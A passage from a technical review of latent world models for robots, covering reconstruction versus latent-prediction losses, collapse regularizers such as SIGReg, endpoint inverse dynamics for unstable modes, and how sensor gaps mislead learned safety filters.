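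*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) keeps reconstruction, adds one of two temporal losses, and lets the decoder use past frames. The correlation between the world model's results and real-world results rose from 0.51 to 0.62 with one temporal loss and to 0.57 with the other. These models generate each prediction by removing noise in steps. With only two steps, the correlation fell to between 0.15 and 0.21 for models trained on reconstruction alone, but was 0.67 for the model with a latent prediction loss.

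None of these results isolates the effect of rarity. A temporal loss can make a small object count for more in the frames around its appearance, but a hazard that appears in 2% of frames still affects only a small share of the predictions.

### Reconstructing only the relevant parts

Another approach is to remove the background from the reconstruction target. In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) gave DreamerV3 the whole image as input but trained it to reconstruct a version with everything blacked out except the robot and the objects it had to handle. The mask marking these regions came from either the simulator or a segmentation network, which finds objects in images and here needed only one to ten labelled examples.

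The experiments used six simulated control tasks with driving videos playing in the background, and four random seeds. Ordinary DreamerV3 failed on all six tasks. With the simulator's masks, the agent did about as well on most tasks as DreamerV3 did without the videos.

In the example of the 4-by-4-pixel hazard, a mask that keeps a tenth of the image, including the hazard, raises the hazard's share of the error from 0.008% to 0.08%. The hazard is still just as rare, but losses that weight rare events more heavily, covered in a later section, would address this.

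Masks can also introduce errors. When the segmentation network missed part of the robot, the world model learned to reproduce the gap. Kim, Lanier and colleagues reduced this problem by training the world model to predict the mask as well. They left a pixel out of the loss when the predicted mask marked it as relevant but the segmentation network did not. This raised the average return from 486 to 619 on a cheetah running task and from 557 to 730 on a running task with a two-legged walker.

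*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) learns a mask instead of relying on one defined by humans. The model divides each 64-by-64 image into an 8-by-8 grid and learns an attention value between 0 and 1 for each cell. It multiplies the pixels by these values before encoding and reconstructs only the weighted image. One loss term keeps the total attention low. An inverse dynamics loss keeps the attention from dropping to zero everywhere, because the model could not infer the action from a blank image.

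TaskSense was compared with DreamerV3 on six tasks with five random seeds, first with plain backgrounds and then with a random natural image behind the robot at every step. The table gives average returns, where higher is better.

| Task | TaskSense, plain | DreamerV3, plain | TaskSense, distracting | DreamerV3, distracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 754.9 | 885.0 | 401.6 | 267.3 |
| Walker Run | 474.0 | 723.9 | 531.2 | 286.2 |
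| Mean of six tasks | 708.4 | 777.3 | 490.2 | 397.0 |

TaskSense did better than DreamerV3 on all six tasks with distracting backgrounds. Islam and Huber say it matches DreamerV3 on nearly all the tasks without them, but its return on Walker Run was about a third lower. Filtering the image seems to lower performance when there is little to filter out.

### Who decides what is relevant?

Kim, Lanier and colleagues chose their masks by hand. For the cheetah, they initially included only its body, and the agent did worse than expected. When they added the ground, it learned faster and came closer to DreamerV3's performance without distractions. The cheetah needs contact with the ground to move, so even specialists had left out something that mattered in a simple simulated task. They also point out that obstacles in driving form an open set, so nobody can list them all in advance.

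A hazard outside the mask is black in every reconstruction target. Its contrast $c$ is zero, so the reconstruction loss does not train the encoder to keep it. The encoder still receives the hazard as input and may keep it if it helps with another objective, such as predicting reward. But an engineer who looks at the reconstructions will see no hazard, and a monitor that compares them with the masked targets will find no error.

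TaskSense automatically assigns relevance according to what helps recover the agent's action. In the cheetah task, it attended to the legs and suppressed the torso and the static scene. In the corridor, the cart rolls the same way whatever the robot does, so before contact the cart may help little in recovering the robot's action. Islam and Huber acknowledge that the features that predict actions may differ from those that matter for long-term reward.

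TaskSense has a further problem with hazards that appear suddenly, because it computes its attention from the previous latent state, before it processes the new image. If the cart rolls into a cell with an attention value of 0.1, its contrast falls to a tenth in both the input and the target. Encoding the cart then reduces the loss by only a hundredth as much, because the formula squares the contrast.

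*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) covers parts of the image, measures how much an existing controller's action changes, and gives the pixels that matter most a higher weight in the reconstruction loss. This makes sense for predicting what that controller will do. But if the controller overlooks cables on the floor, the cables get a low weight, and the world model becomes less likely to reveal the oversight. The background keeps some weight, which is safer than blacking it out.

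*Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) described how to tell relevant from irrelevant parts of an image as an open question. The newer methods identify the relevant parts for particular tasks, using a person's judgement, the agent's actions or a controller's responses, but none of them measures potential harm.

### Reconstruction or semantic latent spaces

An engineer can use an encoder already trained for another purpose instead of deciding which pixels to reconstruct. In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) compared three *semantic* encoders, trained to produce features useful for recognizing and describing what an image shows, with three encoders trained mainly to reconstruct images. They froze each encoder and trained the same type of world model on its latent states, using about 60,000 demonstrations by one type of robot arm.

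They then ran a fixed robot policy inside each world model, eight times on each of 20 test episodes, and used two vision-language models to judge whether it succeeded. They also measured how accurately a planner could recover a sequence of four actions from its outcome, and how well a small network could infer a single action from the encoder's latent states. The results below are for the smallest world model and the encoders' original features.

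| Encoder | Type | Policy success | Planning error | Correlation with true action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 VAE | Reconstruction | 16.9% | 0.612 | 0.507 |
| VA-VAE | Reconstruction | 17.5% | 0.543 | 0.549 |
| Cosmos | Reconstruction | 24.4% | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Semantic | 34.4% | 0.424 | 0.829 |
| Web-DINO | Semantic | 21.2% | 0.474 | 0.820 |
| SigLIP 2 | Semantic | 32.5% | 0.523 | 0.772 |

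The semantic encoders did better on both action measures, policy success and action recovery. Policy success is harder to interpret because a world model that turned failed grasps into successful ones would also score well, even though it would be especially bad for safety. With a larger world model, the gap in policy success narrowed for the two reconstruction encoders tested, SD3 VAE and Cosmos, but the gap in action recovery remained.

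The encoders in the experiment also differ in more than their training objectives. The semantic encoders produce over 1,000 numbers for each image patch, while the others produce 16 or 32. This difference in size is unlikely to fully explain the semantic encoders' advantage in policy success, because compressing their features to 96 numbers did not remove it. But the encoders also differ in architecture and training data.

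World models with reconstruction encoders tended to get objects wrong, for example by inventing a basket or a towel, while those with semantic encoders tended to get geometry and contact wrong, as when a drawer did not open far enough. A model with a semantic encoder might therefore represent a cart in the corridor but predict incorrectly whether the robot will clear it. This may be more dangerous than getting an object wrong when the hazard is a collision.

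Sharper reconstruction does not reliably produce a better world model. *Rethinking Video Autoencoders for Interactive World Models* (2026) compared twelve autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their input. Better reconstructions were associated with better one-step predictions in robot manipulation (a rank correlation of 0.76), but with worse ones in driving (−0.39) and indoor navigation (−0.35). The autoencoder with by far the best reconstructions came second to last in driving and last in indoor navigation.

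### The case for reconstructing everything

Reconstruction needs no labels or rewards because each image is its own target. This helps considerably with hazards, since a reward that changes only in a rare accident gives the encoder almost no training signal the rest of the time. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* found that predicting reward was enough for good representations when rewards were frequent, but that reconstruction can help prevent collapse when they are sparse.

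A pixel loss also covers things that never move. The closed gate in the corridor may stay still for hours, and a method that looks for motion or the effects of actions could ignore it, but a decoder has to draw it in every frame. However, if the gate is closed in every training image, the loss doesn't require the code to include it. The decoder can learn to draw the closed gate without information from the code, so the code may not change when the gate is open.

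The strongest argument for full reconstruction is that it can help the encoder represent objects nobody thought to mark as relevant. If a forklift is parked in the corridor for the first time in a month, full reconstruction creates some training incentive to represent it because it is large. The incentive would be much weaker for a small object such as a dropped bolt.

Models without a decoder lose fine detail. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) trained decoders on the frozen latent states of several world models for a robot arm. The images decoded from LeWorldModel, which predicts latent states and has no pixel loss, showed the general layout but blurred or distorted parts of the robot and the objects, even with a decoder twice as deep. The paper's own model preserved the gripper, a mug and a plate more closely. These details matter for choosing the arm's next action because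 they show small changes in the gripper's pose and the objects' alignment.

In Crafter, a survival game, earlier world models that did not reconstruct pixels performed worse than those that did. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) closed that gap by predicting latent representations instead.

*Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) gives a theoretical rule for choosing between reconstruction and matching embeddings. Reconstruction is preferable when the irrelevant parts of the data vary little and there is little prior knowledge about which image changes to ignore, while matching embeddings is preferable when the irrelevant parts vary a lot. A fixed camera in a quiet warehouse is close to the first case, and a camera on a busy street is close to the second. But applying the rule requires knowing which parts are irrelevant, which is hard for hazards that have not happened yet.

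### Contact without a cause

A latent state can reconstruct an image of a collision perfectly without encoding the cause. A collision in which a cart hits a waiting robot can look the same at the moment of contact as one in which the robot drives into the cart's path. The same latent state can then give a low reconstruction loss for both, because the loss measures only how well the state reconstructs a single image and does not include the action or the previous frame.

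A good reconstruction preserves some of the evidence. If each code includes the positions of the robot and the cart, two successive codes show which of them moved. This is easy with a ceiling camera. With a camera on the robot, the cart grows larger in the image in both accidents. The main visual difference is that the walls slide past only when the robot is moving. A mask that keeps the cart and blacks out the walls removes this evidence from the target.

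Knowing which objects moved isn't enough to identify the cause of a collision. In the crossing example, the cart and the robot were both moving, and the cause depends on what would have happened if the robot had waited. A model trained on reconstruction can represent that they touched, but its loss is the same whichever one moved into the other.

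## Predicting the next latent state

When a world model has a decoder, the latent state must keep enough information about the image for the decoder to reconstruct it. A JEPA has no decoder, and its encoder also produces the prediction target. Training can therefore lower the loss $L_{\text{lat}}$ either by improving the prediction or by making the target easier to predict.

### Total collapse and SIGReg

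The simplest way to make the target easier to predict is to shrink it. If the encoder divides every latent state by 10 and the latent dynamics adjust to the new scale, the squared error falls to a hundredth of its old value, although the model predicts the corridor no better than before. In the limit, shrinking leads to total collapse, where the encoder maps every observation to the same latent state.

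As a safeguard, some engineers freeze an existing encoder and train only the dynamics. Others compute the target with a slowly changing copy of the encoder, or add a *regularizer*, a loss term that penalizes latent states with unwanted statistics. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) introduced sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization (SIGReg), the regularizer that LeWorldModel uses. SIGReg pushes the distribution of latent states toward a bell curve in many dimensions, with the same spread in every direction.

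For a batch of $N$ latent states, let $h_j = w \cdot z_j$ be the projection of the $j$-th state onto a random direction $w$ of length 1. SIGReg compares the distribution of these numbers with a standard bell curve:

$$T(w) = N \int \left| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\mathrm{i}t h_j} - e^{-t^2/2} \right|^2 \omega(t)\, dt$$

The average inside the bars is the *characteristic function* of the projections, which describes their distribution completely, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the characteristic function of the bell curve. The weight $\omega(t)$ keeps the integral finite. SIGReg is the average of $T(w)$ over many random directions $w$. If the projections match in every direction, the whole distribution matches, by the Cramér–Wold theorem. If all latent states are at the origin, the characteristic function of the projections equals 1 for every $t$, so the penalty is large in every direction.

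Balestriero and LeCun chose this target for latent states whose uses aren't known in advance. They compare two codes that hold the same features, one with equal spread in all directions and one without. There is always some task for which a regularized linear readout has a larger systematic error on the uneven code. Because both codes hold the same features, the comparison supports a way to arrange information but doesn't help decide which information to keep.

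The safeguard is also weaker in practice than in theory. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, built batches of 256 codes with 64 numbers each, but let the codes vary in only 32 dimensions. After they adjusted the codes to lower the SIGReg score, a test based on that score accepted 90% of the batches as samples from the full 64-dimensional bell curve. Larger batches made the test more sensitive, but increasing the number of random directions did not.

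The target distribution can also fit an environment poorly. LeWorldModel did worse than two rival models in Two-Room, a simple task in which an agent moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that a scene with so little variety is hard to encode as a 192-dimensional Gaussian distribution.

### A background that fills the code

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models*, tested what happens when the background supplies the variety that SIGReg requires. They used a simulated task in which a robot arm moves a cube. In a second version, they replaced everything more than a metre from the camera with a random photograph that changed only between episodes. The arm, the cube and the effects of actions were identical in both versions.

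LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 74% to 52% in the version with photographs, where the latent states formed one tight cluster per episode even though the arm and the cube moved. Encoding a fixed photograph suits both loss terms because the photograph is perfectly predictable within an episode and varies enough between episodes to give the latent states a bell-curve distribution. Similarly, a delivery robot that works in many corridors could have a latent state that mostly describes the wallpaper. Chen and colleagues raised the success rate to 78% with a contrastive loss that compares moments from the same episode, which the photograph can't help distinguish because it stays the same.

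*AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why SIGReg cannot detect whether different actions lead to different latent states. That is a property of transitions, but SIGReg is computed only from the batch of latent states, without the actions. The batch can therefore have a perfect distribution even if the actions make no difference to the next latent state.

### A robot that leans

The loss can also fail without any distracting background. Suppose the delivery robot balances on two wheels. Let $u$ be its lean from upright in degrees, $s$ the swing of a parcel that hangs from its frame, and $a$ the command to the wheels:

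$$u_{t+1} = 1.2\,u_t + a_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = 0.5\,s_t + a_t$$

Without a command, the lean grows by a fifth at every step and the swing halves. If the encoder keeps only the swing, so that $z = s$, and the latent dynamics are $f(z,a) = 0.5z + a$, the prediction is exact for every state and action. If the swings in the training data follow a standard bell curve and the commands are random with variance 0.75, the next swing has variance $0.25 + 0.75 = 1$ and follows the same bell curve, so SIGReg is also at its minimum.

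Suppose the robot leans by 1 degree while the parcel hangs still. Its latent state is 0, the same as if it stood upright, so a planner that has to keep it upright detects no error and sends no command. The lean grows to 2.5 degrees after 5 steps, 6.2 after 10 and 38 after 20, while the latent state stays at 0, as predicted. The equations describe only small angles, and a real robot would have fallen by step 20.

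The hidden quantity $q$ in the earlier example from Mootz and colleagues grew in the same way, but no action could influence it directly. Here, the command $a = -0.7u$ would have saved the robot by halving the lean at every step, but a controller can't compute that command from the swing.

### What a controller needs

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* exactly when a latent state is good enough to stabilize a linear system. The state follows $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Ba_t$, and the latent state is $z_t = Fx_t$ plus a constant. A *mode* is a direction $v$ that is only multiplied by a factor $\lambda$ at each step when no action is applied, so $Av = \lambda v$. The mode is unstable if $|\lambda| > 1$, marginally stable if $|\lambda| = 1$, and stable if $|\lambda| < 1$. In the example, the lean is an unstable mode with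 factor 1.2.

Their **Lemma 1** assumes that the sensors reveal the whole state over time, and that the actions can influence every mode that does not die out by itself. A controller that receives only latent states, including all past ones, can then bring the system to rest if and only if there is no nonzero $v$ with

$$Av = \lambda v, \qquad Fv = 0, \qquad |\lambda| \ge 1$$

In other words, every unstable or marginally stable mode has to leave a trace in the latent state.

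To see why this is necessary, take two starting states that differ by such a $v$. Their latent states are equal, so the controller chooses the same action for both. The difference between them becomes $\lambda v$, which also doesn't affect the latent state, and after $t$ steps it is $\lambda^t v$. This difference never shrinks, so the controller cannot bring both systems to rest. Conversely, if every such mode affects the latent state, the controller can maintain an estimate of the full state, correct it with each new latent state until the error vanishes, and choose its actions using that estimate.

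**Lemma 2** states that there are systems and data for which an encoder discards all of these modes while the prediction loss and SIGReg both reach their minimum. The proof follows the example of the leaning robot. With suitable coordinates, the state splits into a part $x_u$, which contains the unstable and marginally stable modes, and a part $x_s$ that evolves without any influence from $x_u$:

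$$x_{s,t+1} = A_s x_{s,t} + B_s a_t$$

Let the encoder keep only this part, $z = F_s x_s$, with an invertible matrix $F_s$. Substituting $x_s = F_s^{-1}z$ gives

$$z_{t+1} = M z_t + R\,a_t, \qquad M = F_s A_s F_s^{-1}, \quad R = F_s B_s$$

This is an exact rule for the next latent state, so the prediction loss is zero. If $x_s$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_s$, the choice $F_s = \Sigma_s^{-1/2}$ transforms it into a standard Gaussian, which also minimizes SIGReg. Both terms are then at their minimum, so this solution is optimal whatever the weight of the regularizer.

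A code can have zero prediction loss without revealing the lean, even when the lean affects the parcel. Suppose $s_{t+1} = 0.5s_t + 0.1u_t + a_t$. The code $z = s$ is no longer exactly predictable, and a controller with a memory could work out the lean from it. But the code $z = s - u/7$ satisfies $z_{t+1} = 0.5z_t + \tfrac{6}{7}a_t$ exactly, and the growing mode contributes nothing to it.

### Careful data make it worse

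Lemma 2 shows that the loss permits the failure, not that training leads to it. In the original example, a code that keeps only the lean can also be predicted exactly, and it can follow a bell curve if the leans in the data do, so both codes can have the same loss.

Small disturbances can break the tie in favor of the wrong variable. Suppose the operators kept the robot close to upright, so the lean in a log has a standard deviation of only 0.01, while the swing has one of 0.3. A random disturbance with standard deviation 0.005 affects each variable at every step. SIGReg requires a standard deviation of 1, so the encoder has to scale up whichever variable it keeps, and this scales up the disturbance too. The squared prediction error is $(0.005/0.01)^2 = 0.25$ for the lean and $(0.005/0.3)^2 \approx 0.0003$ for the swing. If the encoder has room for only one variable, the loss is about 900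 times lower when it keeps the swing. This ratio grows when the operators drive more carefully.

Toso and colleagues argue that a policy that avoids catastrophic failure rarely produces the large deviations that would reveal an unstable mode. In a test with growth factors of 1.25 and 0.85, they used the same two spreads for the starting states and trained a one-number code with latent prediction and SIGReg. The model learned an unstable direction far from the true one, and a controller based on it failed to stabilize the system. The same happened with a linear model of a pole balanced on a cart, where the code had three numbers and the state had four.

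In all these linear cases the code has fewer numbers than the state, so it must leave out part of the state. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that if a code follows a standard Gaussian distribution and successive codes are as close together as possible, the code must be a rotated or mirrored copy of the true state. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) explain in *DSReg* that this result assumes the world is Gaussian and statistically the same at all times, every variable decays at the same rate, and the code has as many numbers as the state. These assumptions exclude the problem above, because no variable can grow and the code can't drop a variable without leaving part of itself empty.

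Real encoders often output far more numbers than the physical state has variables. This does not guarantee that they keep the lean, because the extra numbers can encode the background, as they did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

### Recovering the actions

An inverse dynamics loss is another protection against collapse. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) uses it instead of SIGReg. If all latent states are the same, the model can do no better than guess the average action, with an error equal to the variance of the actions. A lower error requires some information in the latent states. On the cube task, the model succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 59% for the same architecture with SIGReg. The two were about equal on three simpler tasks.

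Qiao and colleagues kept SIGReg and added a loss for recovering actions. In Two-Room, raising the weight of that loss from 0.05 to 5 increased the success rate from 85.2% to 92.8%. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) replaces SIGReg with a contrastive version of action recovery.

Recovering one action at a time would not have saved the leaning robot, however. The code that keeps only the swing allows perfect recovery, because $a_t = z_{t+1} - 0.5z_t$. Toso and colleagues instead ask for a whole sequence of $H$ actions, given only the latent states at its two ends. They call this *endpoint inverse dynamics*:

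$$L_{\text{end}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \left\lVert D(z_t, z_{t+H})_k - a_{t+k} \right\rVert^2\right]$$

$D$ is a network that outputs all $H$ actions at once. With $H = 2$, the swing follows $s_{t+2} = 0.25s_t + 0.5a_t + a_{t+1}$. This is one equation with two unknown actions, so the swing alone is no longer enough to recover them. The lean gives a second equation, $u_{t+2} = 1.44u_t + 1.2a_t + a_{t+1}$. Subtracting the first from the second leaves $0.7a_t$ and known state terms, which gives $a_t$ and then $a_{t+1}$. The loss therefore reaches zero when the code keeps both variables, but not when it keeps only the swing.

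Their **Theorem 1** generalizes this. If a linear $D$ (with a constant offset) achieves zero loss, the encoder discards none of the directions in which some sequence of $H$ actions can change the state. If these directions include all the unstable and marginally stable modes, the latent state satisfies the condition in Lemma 1.

The theorem also requires sufficiently varied actions. From almost every starting state, the action sequences in the data must fill some region of the space of all action sequences, so that each action varies independently of the others. A log of an expert who always responds to the same state in the same way does not meet this condition, because the starting state then determines the whole sequence. Whoever collects the data has to add random variation to the commands, which can be dangerous in places such as a loading dock.

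The proof starts from the state after $H$ steps:

$$x_{t+H} = A^H x_t + C_H \mathbf{a}, \qquad C_H = [A^{H-1}B \;\; \cdots \;\; AB \;\; B]$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of $H$ actions. For a fixed starting state, the final latent state varies only through $FC_H\mathbf{a}$. If a linear rule recovers $\mathbf{a}$ from $FC_H\mathbf{a}$ for a whole region of sequences, two different sequences can never give the same final latent state. If the encoder discards a reachable direction $v = C_H\mathbf{q}$, then $FC_H\mathbf{q} = Fv = 0$. The sequence $\mathbf{q}$ then has the same effect on the latent state as no action, so $\mathbf{q}$ and therefore $v$ must be zero.

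Zero loss requires that $mH$, where $m$ is the number of components in each action, not exceed the number of state variables or the size of the code. But $H$ also has to be large enough for the actions to reach the modes in question. In the leaning example, one step can only raise $u$ and $s$ together by equal amounts, and changing the lean alone takes two steps. By the same reasoning, a linear model of a pole on a cart, with four state variables and one action, needs $H = 4$. Toso and colleagues trained their image-based models with $H = 3$ and did not require zero loss, so their experiments test a practical version of the method that the theorem does not cover.

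Under some additional assumptions, Toso and colleagues also prove that the directions in which actions leave the largest effects converge to the unstable modes as $H$ grows. In the example, the squared effects of the actions over three steps add up to $1 + 1.2^2 + 1.2^4 \approx 4.5$ for the lean and $1 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^4 \approx 1.3$ for the swing. Over ten steps, the totals are about 85 and 1.3. The directions with the largest effects help most in recovering the actions when the code is small or the data are noisy, which gives a reason to expect the practical version to work.

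### Balancing, walking and finding a way through a maze

CartPole is a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. The encoder received two successive images, the difference between them, and direct measurements of all four physical variables. Nothing was therefore missing from its input. Toso and colleagues tried three controllers on each latent state, with ten trials of 300 steps:

- a *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR), which approximates the latent dynamics near the upright position by a linear system and computes a feedback rule from it;
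- a sampling planner, which tries out many action sequences, takes the first step of the best one and plans again;
- a gradient planner, which improves an action sequence by following the slope of the predicted distance to the goal.

| Training | LQR success | Share of LQR steps near upright | Sampling planner | Gradient planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction, SIGReg | 0% | 20% | 100% | 90% |
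| Multi-step prediction, SIGReg | 0% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| One-step prediction, endpoint loss | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

The LQR results resemble the loss of an unstable mode in Lemma 2, but the encoder seems to have kept the falling motion. The planners also worked from the latent state and kept the pole up, which, by the argument behind Lemma 1, they could hardly have done without that information. Toso and colleagues conclude that the SIGReg models retained enough information for repeated planning but were too inaccurate near upright for a linear controller. The experiment therefore shows distorted dynamics near the balance point, but the complete loss of an unstable mode has been established only for linear systems.

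Success also depended on the measurements. In a variant with a frozen image encoder called iBOT, removing them reduced the success of all three controllers to 0% with every loss tested, probably because the images alone did not reliably reveal velocities. In another variant, the encoder received only the measurements, and the endpoint loss gave LQR success of 80% with one type of prediction network and 0% with another. Control can therefore fail even when the latent state contains the right information, if the dynamics model does not fit it well.

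Walker2D is a simulated two-legged robot that falls unless it keeps correcting its gait. The sampling planner started from the actions of an already trained walking policy and improved them with each world model. The averages over ten trials were:

| World model | Speed | Distance | Final torso height |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator itself | 3.61 m/s | 14.43 m | 1.21 m |
| One-step prediction, SIGReg | 0.08 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.98 m |
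| Multi-step prediction, SIGReg | 0.46 m/s | 0.66 m | 0.85 m |
| One-step prediction, endpoint loss | 2.91 m/s | 9.15 m | 0.92 m |

With the endpoint loss, the agent walked instead of hardly moving. It is less clear that the loss prevented falls, since the torso ended about 30 centimetres lower than with the simulator and slightly lower than with one of the SIGReg models.

PointMaze, in which a point must navigate a U-shaped maze, served as a comparison because it has no growing modes. With multi-step prediction, the sampling planner reached the goal in 90% of trials with either loss. LQR succeeded in 80% of trials with the endpoint loss and 60% with SIGReg, and the gradient planner in 90% and 100%, respectively. Each combination had ten trials, so these differences amount to one or two runs. The large gains appeared only in the tasks where something can fall over, as the theory predicts,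 although all the models came from a single random seed.

The two losses can also work together. On CartPole, training with multi-step prediction and the endpoint loss led to prediction error that grew steadily over long rollouts. Adding SIGReg kept the error bounded, and LQR still succeeded in every trial.

### Why forward information is different

Rakelly and colleagues proved that a code is sufficient for action values if it carries as much forward information as the full state does. The code that keeps only the swing is perfectly predictable and well spread out, but this does not make it a counterexample, because a low prediction error and a bell-shaped distribution do not ensure that a code carries that much forward information.

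In the version with disturbances, a normally distributed variable with variance 1 and squared prediction error $e$ has $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1/e)$ bits of forward information. Without disturbances, the forward information would be infinite for both variables. The lean provides 1 bit and the swing 5.9 bits, so a code with both can carry up to 6.9 bits. The code with only the swing falls short of that maximum, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover it.

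A better loss would not entirely solve this. The theorem assumes an encoder with enough capacity to reach the maximum. If the code has room for only one of the two variables, maximizing forward information also favors the swing, which carries 5.9 bits compared with 1 for the other variable. The encoder may then discard the bit the robot needs to stay upright.

### Falling over and running into things

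An unstable mode is a small deviation that grows unless something corrects it. Tipping, falling and self-reinforcing skids are hazards of this kind. For these hazards, Lemma 1 lists precisely what the latent state must retain, and the endpoint loss is a plausible way to make it do so.

The drop at the end of the corridor is a different kind of hazard. A four-wheeled robot rolling towards it is stable, and the danger comes from where the edge is. Similarly, the pan of wax can pass 72°C while warming towards a steady temperature, with no growing deviation.

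Lemma 1 assumes that actions can influence every marginally stable mode. An obstacle's position is such a mode, because it stays constant and so has a growth factor of exactly 1. But wheel commands cannot move a wall, so the lemma does not cover the wall's position. Theorem 1's guarantee likewise covers only what the actions can affect, which excludes the wall and, until the robot touches it, the cart.

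Even an object that the robot can push may be represented less accurately with an inverse dynamics loss than with SIGReg. Ivashkov and colleagues tested this in a task where an agent pushes a block. A linear readout of the latent state explained 66% of the variance in the block's orientation with their inverse dynamics loss and 93% with SIGReg, although the agent's position was slightly easier to read with inverse dynamics. A loss for recovering actions also failed to make the maze encoder keep the position of its block.

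## What the sensors show and what the model must predict

A different encoder could have kept information about the block in the maze, because the camera showed the block. But no training objective can make an encoder recover the temperature of the pan of wax from a single colour image. A robot with only a colour camera can still learn to handle the pan safely if its world model was trained to predict more than colour images.

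### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

*What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), the current version of the paper on the wax, distinguishes two ways sensors can fall short. In an *estimation gap*, the sensors do not show whether the system is in danger now. A pan just above the temperature limit can look the same as one just below it. In a *prediction gap*, a failure is easy to see once it happens, but the observations before it do not show whether an action will cause it.

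Their second robot experiment has a gap of the latter kind. A robot arm pours from an opaque bottle that may contain rice. Spilled rice is obvious in a camera image, but before the pour a full bottle looks the same as an empty one, even though a tilt that is harmless with the empty bottle can cause a spill with the full one. A tactile sensor helps because the weight of the rice changes how the bottle presses against the gripper.

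Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Viable World Models*, describe a similar case in which a robot arm pushes a freestanding wall along a fixed path. The wall slides or tips over depending on the friction of the floor, and the first image doesn't show which will happen. They argue that more recordings of the same kind cannot settle such cases, because several physical systems fit the same images. A model should instead gather other evidence or give a separate forecast for each possibility. For the wall, a gentle trial push might provide enough evidence.

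### Avoiding the sight of failure

Kim and colleagues first studied the estimation gap in a simulation. A small vehicle can drive across a round hot plate, and it fails if the vehicle's heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In infrared images the vehicle brightens as it warms, but in colour images it looks burnt only after it has left the plate.

They trained a Dreamer world model and a safety filter that learns from its rollouts. The filter assigns each latent state a value:

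$$V(z) = (1-\beta)\,\ell(z) + \beta \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the score of a failure classifier, which is negative for failures, and $\beta$ is a discount factor just below 1. Apart from discounting, $V(z)$ is the lowest score on the path ahead if the agent takes the best actions it can find in the rollouts. If a planned action leads to a state whose value is too low, the filter replaces that action with a fallback chosen to keep the value high.

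The vehicle started on the plate, cool and at rest. With infrared images, the filter accelerated it off the plate before it overheated, but with colour images alone, the filter kept it there and it burned. This happened because leaving the plate could make the vehicle look burnt in the rollouts, which lowered the score, while staying never made it look burnt.

The robot arm made a comparable mistake with the wax. It could only move up and down, and Kim and colleagues labelled a moment unsafe when the wax exceeded a set brightness in the infrared image. They compared three world models, each with its own filter, in 20 trials per filter:

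| Sensors during use | Images to reconstruct in training | Trials with a safe lift |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 3 |
| Colour and infrared | Colour and infrared | 20 |
| Colour | Colour and infrared | 20 |

The first row gives the 85% failure rate mentioned earlier. With so few trials, the filter's true rate of safe lifts could be from 4% to 39%. A trial also ended when the filter's own classifier flagged a failure, so the wax may not have overheated in all 17 failed trials.

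The rollouts show why the first filter did not lift the pan. Given the lifting commands, the colour-only model predicted the movement correctly, but its classifier labelled the lifted pan a failure. Lifting was the only action that would have helped, but it did not increase $\max_a V(f(z,a))$, so the filter never learned to use it. A higher threshold for intervening would have triggered the fallback sooner but would not have improved it.

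### How much a sensor reveals about danger

An engineer would like to find such a gap before a robot is standing over a hotplate. Kim and colleagues propose estimating the mutual information between an observation and the safety label. They freeze the image encoder and train a *linear probe*, a small model that computes the probability of danger from a weighted sum of the encoder's features. Let $X$ be the features and $Y$ the label, safe or unsafe. The mutual information is

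$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

The first term depends only on how common unsafe moments are. The second requires the true probability of danger given the features, $P(Y \mid X)$, which nobody knows. The probe supplies an estimate $Q(Y \mid X)$ instead, and its average logarithmic loss on new data is

$$H(P,Q) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln Q(Y \mid X)\big] = H(Y \mid X) + D(P \,\Vert\, Q)$$

$D(P \,\Vert\, Q)$ measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. The loss is therefore at least $H(Y \mid X)$, which gives a lower bound:

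$$I(Y;X) \ge H(Y) - H(P,Q)$$

Dividing the bound by $H(Y)$ gives the share of the uncertainty about safety that the probe removes. A probe that always predicts the overall frequency of danger scores 0, and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Features | Wax: share removed | Wax: accuracy | Hot plate: share removed | Hot plate: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.182 | 0.864 |
| Infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.909 | 0.982 |
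| Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.903 | 0.981 |

A score of 0.221 means that most of the uncertainty remains, even though the accuracy is 0.870. Two probes can be equally accurate but remove different amounts of uncertainty. Suppose again that 10 of 100 moments are unsafe. A probe that always reports a 10% chance of danger is right 90% of the time but removes no uncertainty. A second probe identifies 80 moments as certainly safe and gives the other 20, which include all the unsafe ones, a 50% chance of danger. It is also right 90% of the time, because either verdict on those 20 produces 10 errors. But it lowers the uncertainty from 0.47 bits to 0.20, a reduction of 57%, so a safety filter could make good use of it, unlike the first probe.

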